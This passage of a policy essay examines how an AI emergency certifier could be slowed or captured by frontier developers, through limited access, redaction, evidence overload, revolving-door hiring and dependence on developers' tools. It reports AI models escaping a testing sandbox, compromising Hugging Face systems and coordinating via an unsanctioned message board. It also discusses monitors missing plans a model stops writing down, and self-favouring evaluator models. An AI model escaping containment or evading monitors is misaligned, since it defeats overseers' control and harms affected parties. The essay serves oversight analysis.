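| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

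OpenAI's embedded assessors have less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

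Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the programme as a whole because nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one. That seems fair. But because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI wrote most of the limits and could write tighter ones next time.

### Refusing, delaying and narrowing access

The simplest way for a developer to keep evidence from an official is to refuse access to its model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute had no way to compel it. The refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic had something to hide. Two weeks later METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and the fear in Britain was that Washington would become the only place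 where governments review frontier models.

Developers can also limit what a certifier sees by delaying access instead of refusing it. Altman made his promise on 12 September, OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November, and Transluce's access was due to start in early December. That is about twelve weeks from promise to access, nearly twice as long as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last. Contracts, staff vetting and secure computers all take time, so OpenAI may not have stalled. In an emergency, the certifier would lack access either way, so it has good reason to arrange access long before it needs any.

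Narrowing the scope of an assessment is hard to detect, because the assessor can answer the agreed question honestly and still miss the danger. If METR finds nothing alarming in OpenAI's largest training run, a model from a smaller run could still be misbehaving. There are also honest reasons for a narrow scope, since six people can't examine a whole company in four months and a report on everything would probably be shallow.

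Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, for example if it finds something odd, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This disclosure protects against quiet obstruction, though the public will learn of a refusal only when the report comes out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

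METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what redaction can do. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters to a certifier because models that improve much faster than expected may gain dangerous abilities before the developer's safeguards are ready.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not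 have surprised them.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

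Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might reach a different conclusion.

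Anthropic's August risk report is a smaller but more revealing case, because METR could compare the public version with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic publicly reported a substantial speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

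The public sentence was true, and Anthropic had some basis for it, but an official who read only that sentence would have been more confident than the company was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was not an emergency, but if something similar happened with a more dangerous capability, a certifier could easily lose the weeks between the company's first private doubts and an outsider's report.

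Redaction does less harm when the certifier can read the unredacted text. METR's staff read the evidence before Anthropic removed it, and an IVO under the FRONTIER Act might do the same. Redaction mainly harms those who must rely on the published version, which for now includes most legislators.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it would also keep an engineer's remark about three escapes in June out of the report unless the company confirmed it or Apollo found the records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits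 the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the conditions Apollo works under "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

### Holding back publication and future access

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security flaw at the company that attackers could exploit. But it also delays the warning to a certifier who relies on the published report to learn of the danger, and in a fast-moving emergency even two weeks could be too long.

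The ban on publishing about internal-only models seems worse, because an early warning is most likely to appear in such models. Transluce will test at least one, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but isn't a public authority. If Transluce found something terrible in an unreleased model, the committee would know and the company might act, but the government wouldn't get a copy of the findings under the agreement as Transluce describes it.

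A developer can also make an assessor worry about keeping its access next year. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, made a similar complaint to Axios about voluntary disclosure in general. He called the companies' efforts good but said they rested only on "their goodwill" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

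An unspoken threat to withdraw access leaves no record, so it is hard to know how much such threats matter. METR's history is mildly reassuring. It published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and the company gave it more access in the autumn. METR still went on to criticise the August risk report. Those findings were embarrassing, but none put a product at risk of being taken off the market. An assessor whose next report could cost the developer billions would have more reason to fear losing access.

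### Too much evidence

A developer can also slow the certifier by handing over far more than anyone can read. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this tactic in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies that write rules must consider the material that interested parties send them, and the parties face no penalty for sending too much. Wagner used the term "information capture" for gaining control over an agency's decisions through excessive information and the time and money needed to process it. Groups with less money can't keep up and may drop out of the process.

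Wagner was writing about rulemaking, which takes years, and an AI emergency would leave much less time to read. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each transcript of an agent's work, a team the size of METR's at Anthropic could read about 13,000 in eleven weeks if it did nothing else. A developer running several thousand agents might produce more than that in a day. It could send the certifier every transcript, call this full transparency, and be confident that nobody would find the few that mattered.

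A certifier can read transcripts faster with AI, but it would then depend on a developer's product to find evidence against that developer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. A simpler precaution is to make the company list its most worrying incidents and have a named executive sign the list. The list might be wrong, but investigating an omission would be much easier than searching a million transcripts for one incident.

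### The escape into Hugging Face

The July incident is the closest there has been to a test of how such evidence gets out. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a few days before 23 July that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, described several agents communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Her mention of several agents may not conflict with the report of two models, since a developer can run many agents on one model.

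OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the company tried to conceal it. But the important period for a certifier is between the first sign of trouble inside the company and the disclosure. The agents' logs would help date that first sign and might show whether staff had missed earlier attempts.

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also had a security lapse, for more information. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs the members had asked for. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2 September 2026), Casar said OpenAI's reply had revealed improper sandboxing and flawed security practices, both at the company and in outside software it relied on.

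Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. One was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told any government body or affected party. A certifier would want that number early to help judge whether the July escape was an isolated event or part of a pattern. Casar asked both companies to respond again by 15 September.

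Outside investigators made more progress than Congress. Curi reports that METR had finished investigating the incident by mid-September. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. By then OpenAI had identified six more incidents and published a voluntary scheme for reporting them. In Britain, six weeks after the kill-switch bill appeared, Onwurah was still asking the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed for events like this.

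Apollo Research say that testing the finished model before release could not have caught the escape, because it arose much earlier in development. A reporting law might have helped, since both federal bills would give developers a deadline for telling the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would also have required the company to preserve model weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did. That duty may prove as useful as the deadline, since investigators can't reconstruct an escape from logs the company has deleted.

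### Should the law compel access?

The two bills would compel access in different ways. If the FRONTIER Act worked as its sponsors' summary describes, an IVO could demand the unredacted evidence that Anthropic chose to show METR. Under the narrower July text, a developer's lawyers could argue for a week over whether the IVO needed it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security subpoena power, backed by civil penalties of up to $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in August was running at about $178 million a day, so a company of that size could afford the fine for a long time.

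One of developers' two serious objections is security. Whoever holds copies of a frontier model's weights or training methods becomes a target for spies, and small organisations are often easier to break into than large ones. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the material there. But the developer then controls the building, the computers and the logins, and could cut off access when it suits them.

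The other objection is that the evidence is valuable to competitors. On 4 December Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

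Besides protecting profits, there is a safety reason to withhold evidence of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. A less careful rival might learn from it how to do the same, which could bring an emergency closer. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for keeping the material out of print but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

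Byrne's distinction seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a certifier than to a committee of politicians. A certifier could reduce the risk of a leak by restricting the material to a few vetted specialists. Trade secrecy justifies choosing those readers carefully and punishing leaks, but it is a poor reason to withhold evidence from the one official who could act on it.

When access is confidential, the public can't tell whether the official is using it well. A certifier could ignore a frightening log without the public finding out. The US government has already been reluctant to disclose information about AI testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a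 freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Legal power to demand information won't get a certifier everything it needs. Boeing withheld information about the 737 MAX from a regulator with far stronger legal powers than METR has. A subpoena also works best when officials know what to ask for, and they often learn that by talking to staff. NPR quotes Von Arx on such interviews: "They tell you what you're missing." Employees may say less when the company's lawyers are present, so a certifier with subpoena powers would still want assessors inside the company who can talk to staff without asking permission.

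## Staff who move between developers and the certifier

Former employees of AI developers often know best what to ask those companies for. A certifier that hires them learns how companies log their models' behaviour and which results would alarm the engineers. It may also have staff who own shares in the company under investigation or hope to work there again.

### Four kinds of tie

Somebody who joins the certifier from a developer where colleagues have spent years telling each other that their safeguards work may honestly think an emergency less likely than an outsider would. But the recruit will also understand the evidence faster. In the earlier example, halving the speed of the evidence delayed a declaration longer than a fivefold bias did. If inexperience slows a certifier that much, a biased expert would declare an emergency before an impartial novice would. Some recruits, like the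 worried employees in Allen's interviews, may instead err towards false alarms.

An official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to annoy it. This probably matters less for the Secretary of Commerce, who can expect a comfortable career in any case, than for a 30-year-old who tests models in the Secretary's department. Even if nobody at the company had mentioned a job, the tester could file a doubtful result as inconclusive or ask for one more experiment.

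An employee whom a developer lends to the certifier on secondment may be guaranteed a return to the company. The secondee's next promotion then depends on managers whose product the certifier might switch off. A secondee could also tell the company what the certifier suspects, giving its lawyers more time to prepare. A similar dispute arose in Britain in 2013, when the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four biggest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws, then advising clients on how to use those laws to pay less tax.

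Officials who keep shares or options in a former employer have a direct financial stake in the decision. Suppose an official holds $1 million of these shares and an emergency order would cut their price by a fifth. Declaring an emergency would cost that official $200,000, about a year's pay for a senior American civil servant, even if the emergency were real. A catastrophe would also lower the share price, which gives the official some reason to declare, but only if investigators would trace the harm to the company. Shares in a rival could make an official too quick to declare.

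A developer may also have power over shares that a former employee has already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose such shares if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it dropped the terms. A certifier's employee bound by such an agreement would have good reason not to criticise the developer.

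### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Researchers disagree about how the hope of a private-sector job affects the way officials enforce rules. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two hypotheses. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, companies hire officials for their connections, so officials go easy on potential employers. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, companies hire officials for their skill, so ambitious officials work harder and enforce the rules more strictly to show that skill.

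The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them, then traced which examiners later joined which firms, mostly law firms that handle patents for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, and the result held after the economists allowed for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was. The office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners weren't picking easy cases from firms they liked.

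Tabakovic and Wollmann found several patterns that make it less likely that examiners favoured their future employers only because they admired the firms' work. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. It extended to other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, where grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed in government did not. The patents that examiners granted to future employers also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

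Analysts at credit rating agencies show a similar but smaller bias. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

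The same job prospects can also make analysts more accurate. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt between 2000 and 2009. Kempf scored each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to their ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated.

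Banks might have picked the analysts who were already best. To separate effort from talent, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's work changed when a move became more likely, for instance because banks were hiring or because colleagues who had started in the same year were leaving. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But there was also some favouritism. Being optimistic about a particular bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job there, though being optimistic in general did not help.

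deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Moving from the middle of the range of specialisation to the 75th percentile went with 28% higher damages, and with a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

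Some of these lawyers showed signs of leniency, including those based in Washington, where they could more easily get to know senior officials. A smaller sample of lawyers who had come from private firms showed no consistent difference in leniency, which is mildly reassuring about industry hires.

Staff at banking regulators also seem to leave for the private sector more often when enforcement is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found this pattern in about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left during those periods. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for officials' knowledge of the rules, and officials may therefore favour complicated rules. They admit that the test is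 somewhat naive, since it compares whole states and years and could miss favours by individuals. A bank in trouble might also hire a former official for influence.

### How much of this applies to a declaration

The Moody's analysts each issued about a hundred ratings, enough for a bank to see who was good. A certifier would issue too few declarations for anyone to judge its staff that way, so their incentive to be accurate would be much weaker.

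Routine testing could supply part of the missing record. If staff published an assessment of every major model, outsiders could check their judgement against what later happened, and staff would benefit from a reputation for accuracy. This is not currently happening in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the federal testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

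The SEC study applies best to the hearing after a provisional order, when government lawyers have to defend the decision. It is much weaker evidence about whether officials would issue the order, because deHaan and colleagues could not see investigations that ended without charges, and a certifier's most important favour to a developer would be to do nothing. *Revolving Regulators*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to help stave off enforcement, including ones involving Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. POGO picked out the troubling cases, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff as a whole inconclusive.

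AI officials may also be less strict than the SEC's lawyers because their prospective employers have different interests. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is aggressive, so it has little reason to avoid hiring an aggressive prosecutor. A developer would bear the losses from an emergency order itself. It might still want to hire the official who found the flaw in its model, but it is unlikely to hire someone for shutting it down.

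The patent study is the closest match for the early stages, before anyone outside the office knows there is a problem. Patent examiners have a lot of discretion, their supervisors tend to approve their decisions with little scrutiny, and the firm knows the examiner's name. A tester who reads a model's transcripts alone might be in much the same position. The finding about ZIP codes is worrying because several leading developers are based in San Francisco, and a tester who wanted to work there might be lenient with all of them. However, patent examiners make hundreds of small decisions. People may behave better when lives are at stake, but none of these studies can settle whether they do.

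Officials may also have few attractive jobs outside the industry. According to an article in ProMarket, SEC lawyers hardly ever move to the firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the skills overlap and the work can pay extremely well. AI testers can at least go to METR, Apollo or a university, where being hard on developers wouldn't count against them, though those employers can't offer shares in a frontier developer.

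Demand for former officials would probably rise if Congress passed one of the bills. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* finds that companies appoint between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that apply to those companies tighten by one standard deviation. Some developers would be hiring people who could help them comply. But the new certifier could start losing staff to developers soon after training them.

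### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, later wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that the government had ousted Burns after four days, and that many people blamed the government's hostility to his former employer. The department said it selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

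MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to those ties. Anthropic and the administration were in open conflict at the time. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

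If the press accounts are right, politicians removed Burns, an expert, because they distrusted one company, which is evidence of political control over the testing office. The case should not be called industry capture, because Burns had no time to favour anybody and there is no public evidence that Anthropic arranged his appointment or that a rival arranged his removal.

The administration could still have had a reasonable worry, because the head of a testing office has to make decisions about every developer, including their own last employer. It could have dealt with this by applying an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, checking whether Burns still had a financial interest in Anthropic and giving decisions about its models to a deputy. The same rule would have applied to someone from Google or Meta. Removing Burns outright gave other experts from industry a reason to stay away.

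His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. According to ABC News, the centre still had no permanent director in early November. Developers may have benefited, whether or not they wanted this, because an office without a settled leader is badly placed to challenge them.

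### Moves in Britain, and from government to developers

Britain's AI Security Institute recruited heavily from developers when it was new. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The institute would have struggled to test frontier models without people like them, and their moves don't show that it has treated either company leniently.

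Anthropic has hired people from the American and British governments. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing centre, joined the company after leaving government in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year and said he would give the money to charity. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, was once a special adviser to the British prime minister (Willison, 2026). By June 2026, Graham was reportedly on the way to meet the US Commerce Department about export controls on Anthropic's models. British restrictions on lobbying former colleagues would not cover a meeting with US officials.

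A developer that wants to find dangerous abilities in its own models needs the same specialists as the government, and there are not many of them. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, treats the hiring of former officials as a way for the industry to get lax rules and lucrative contracts. That may be true of some appointments, especially when companies hire former officials as lobbyists, but it is too simple as a general explanation.

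### Selling shares and stepping aside

Making officials sell their shares in developers removes a financial conflict while keeping their knowledge. US law lets officials defer capital gains tax when the government requires them to sell, but selling can still be expensive. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell at short notice, and recruits may have to give up options that would have been worth more than several years of government pay. Some good candidates would refuse, but an official with a large stake in a developer has such an obvious reason to delay certifying an emergency that losing a few candidates seems worth it. The rule should also cover shares in rival developers.

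Recusal helps with friendships and loyalty to old colleagues, which divestment does not address. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that directly affects their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials off matters involving a former employer for a year. An agency can make exceptions, and would be under great pressure to do so if only two of its staff understood a dangerous model.

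The more broadly a recusal rule applies, the more expertise the certifier loses. Suppose a certifier has twelve specialists, four from each of three developers. If they step aside only when their former employer is involved, eight can still work on a case involving one developer. A rule barring anyone with an industry background from taking part in a declaration would exclude all twelve. The narrower rule is much better, provided that the specialists have sold their shares.

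Recusal also prevents an expert from giving advice, because the law counts advice as taking part. Congress could write an exception that lets recused staff answer technical questions on the record but not recommend a decision. It should also watch for developers using recusal to remove experts from a case. A company could open job talks with the two officials who best understood its model, and if they showed interest, both would have to leave the case. Officials can avoid this by turning the company down immediately.

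These laws apply to government employees. An IVO's staff would work for a private body, so Congress or the Under Secretary would need to impose similar duties on them.

A ban on secondees taking part in declarations seems easy to justify. They could still build tests and explain how developers train models, but they should not read files about their own employer, because even a secondee with no say in the decision could warn the company. The ban would cause problems in a crisis if an office had filled its most technical jobs with secondees and had nobody else who could interpret test results.

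Governments may be tempted to rely on developers' employees. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme announced in December 2025, lets partner companies, including OpenAI, nominate employees for periods in government. The scheme covers technical work across many agencies rather than AI testing in particular, but a certifier short of engineers could easily turn to it for staff.

### Making officials wait

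A cooling-off period restricts what officials can do for a time after they leave. The usual American version is fairly weak. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* reports that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, could not personally appear before the agency for a year on behalf of his new firm's clients, but could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes. Such a rule limits how officials use their connections after the move, but they can still take the job, so they still have an incentive to be lenient while in office.

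A ban on taking the job is stronger. American bank examiners who have had a senior role in examining a bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving government. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators joining financial institutions they have regulated.

Several of the economists whose studies found favouritism are wary of broad bans. Kempf argues that stopping analysts from joining any bank would weaken their incentive to do good work, and that a ban covering only companies they had recently rated would do less damage. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions can deter talented people from government work. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a similar warning from Lucca and colleagues. They found that 88% of people who started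 in banking regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and that the best educated left soonest.

There are so few frontier AI developers that a tester who spent two years at the certifier might have examined models from all of them. A ban on joining any company whose models they had tested would then cover the whole frontier industry. A better rule might apply only to developers involved in a referral, an order or a serious incident that the official had worked on in the past year. Testers could then still move after routine work, when there is less to gain from leniency.

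A year out of the industry would also hurt an AI researcher more than it would a lawyer, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. The government could partly compensate leavers by paying them during the ban, though this would not keep their knowledge current. If a 40-person office lost staff at the same rate as the later group of bank regulators, about 14% would leave each year, and paying each of them $200,000 would cost about $1.1 million a year. That is affordable for a body that might have to stop a catastrophe, but it is a lot for the testing centre on its present $10 million budget.

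### Paying more

Higher pay reduces the temptation to leave without banning departures. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the pay of patent examiners after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including bonuses, in 2024. An examiner without a law degree could expect $100,000 or more as a patent agent, and one with a law degree could start at up to $160,000 as a patent attorney. Examiners showed favouritism even though the pay gap was sometimes small.

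The pay gap between government and industry is much larger in AI. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic was offering salaries above $300,000 for many research engineering jobs, not counting shares.

If Congress raised the pay of twenty specialists from $200,000 to $600,000, the increase would cost $8 million a year, about as much as Anthropic's revenue for 65 minutes at the rate it had reached in August. The obstacle is political, because the specialists would earn more than the President, who gets $400,000, and other federal scientists would ask why they were paid so much less.

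Congress could defer part of certifier employees' pay. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar scheme in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), in which officials would earn more than they could elsewhere and lose a pension if caught misbehaving. A certifier could withhold a large bonus until two years after an employee left, and cancel it if the person joined a developer they had investigated. A developer could offer to replace the lost bonus, but that would make the hire more expensive and might leave a record.

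## Dependence on developers for money, equipment and judgement

A certifier could pay its staff well, make them sell their shares in the companies it oversees, and still depend on those companies. It might need a developer's computers to run a test and the developer's engineers to explain the result. This dependence can delay a declaration even if no one offers a favour.

Some dependence is normal in regulation. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study of financial supervision based on confidential interviews, notes that firms know more than their regulators, so staff on both sides have to work closely together. It adds that it is hard to say objectively whether these relationships are essential or corrupting.

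### Borrowed equipment and borrowed judgement

Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, particularly when the model works as an agent for hours. If one run costs $200 and a certifier wants 1,000 runs on each of ten models, the tests will cost $2 million. A developer might offer to run them free on its own machines. It would then see what the certifier was looking for, and in a busy week it might put paying customers ahead of the tests.

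Renting computing power from a big cloud company may not make the certifier independent of developers, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The US government has supercomputers at its national laboratories, but a developer would have to hand over a model's weights before anyone could run it there.

Developers also build many of the tests for dangerous abilities. Even a test built in good faith can miss a danger that its builders never thought of. Certifiers have a legal reason to worry about such gaps under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act. Before making a finding of imminent risk, the Secretary of Commerce must apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published and attach the results.

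If the published method looked for suspicious plans in a model's chain of thought, and the model had stopped writing its plans down, the test would find nothing and the developer's lawyers would cite that result in court. The Secretary could still make the finding, but would have to explain why the government's own method was wrong. A provisional order doesn't need this assessment, so a bad method would do the most harm when the Secretary tried to replace the provisional order with a final one. Britain's AI Security Institute has reduced this kind of dependence by building its own testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use and alter.

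A certifier might also use a developer's model to search transcripts for signs of trouble, as METR used Anthropic's models to analyse data. If that model is also the one under investigation, it would be reporting on copies of itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models could often recognise their own summaries and tended to score them too highly. Those models were far weaker than today's, and scoring a summary is very different from reporting an escape, but relying on one model still seems unwise.

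The certifier could use models from two companies to review transcripts, and plant fake escapes in some of them. If a model flagged 45 of 50 planted escapes, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar real ones, unless it could distinguish the planted escapes from real ones.

Of the things a certifier gets from developers, their engineers' judgement is the hardest to replace. Suppose a tester finds that an agent deleted its own logs, and an engineer at the company explains that a routine script does this every night. The explanation is probably correct, and the tester was right to ask for it. But people who built a safeguard may trust it too much, and a certifier without its own specialists can't check what they say. If evidence doubles the certifier's estimate of the odds of an emergency every week, as in the earlier example, a mistaken reassurance that halves them delays a declaration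 by a week. Testers could at least write down their own interpretation before they hear the company's.

### The US testing centre

The federal testing centre, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, would find it hard to avoid depending on developers. It can't order a developer to stop, but a Secretary of Commerce handling an urgent referral would probably turn to it for tests.

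The centre's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The head of the centre's parent institute is also its acting director.

The FRONTIER Act might not do much to reduce this dependence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill never mentions the centre. The bill gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office it creates in a single line of the definitions. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the federal scale. The July text does neither, although the new office would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs and much else.

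The White House has also taken closer control of the centre:

- In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Members of Congress began asking why in August.
- In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.
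- In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked centre officials to report to it informally.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. There may also be a security reason to publish less, because attackers can use a report on what a model can do.

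None of this shows industry capture. The small budget is a weakness, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase it. The reporting line to the White House is a form of political control. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that developers asked for the halt to publication, or for Congress to drop the $100 million, and that officials did it for them. The published accounts contain none.

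A weak or politically controlled centre could still be easier to capture. A centre with few engineers has to accept more of what a company's engineers tell it. A developer that wanted a finding softened might need to persuade only one White House office, and if the centre published nothing, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with the final one.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

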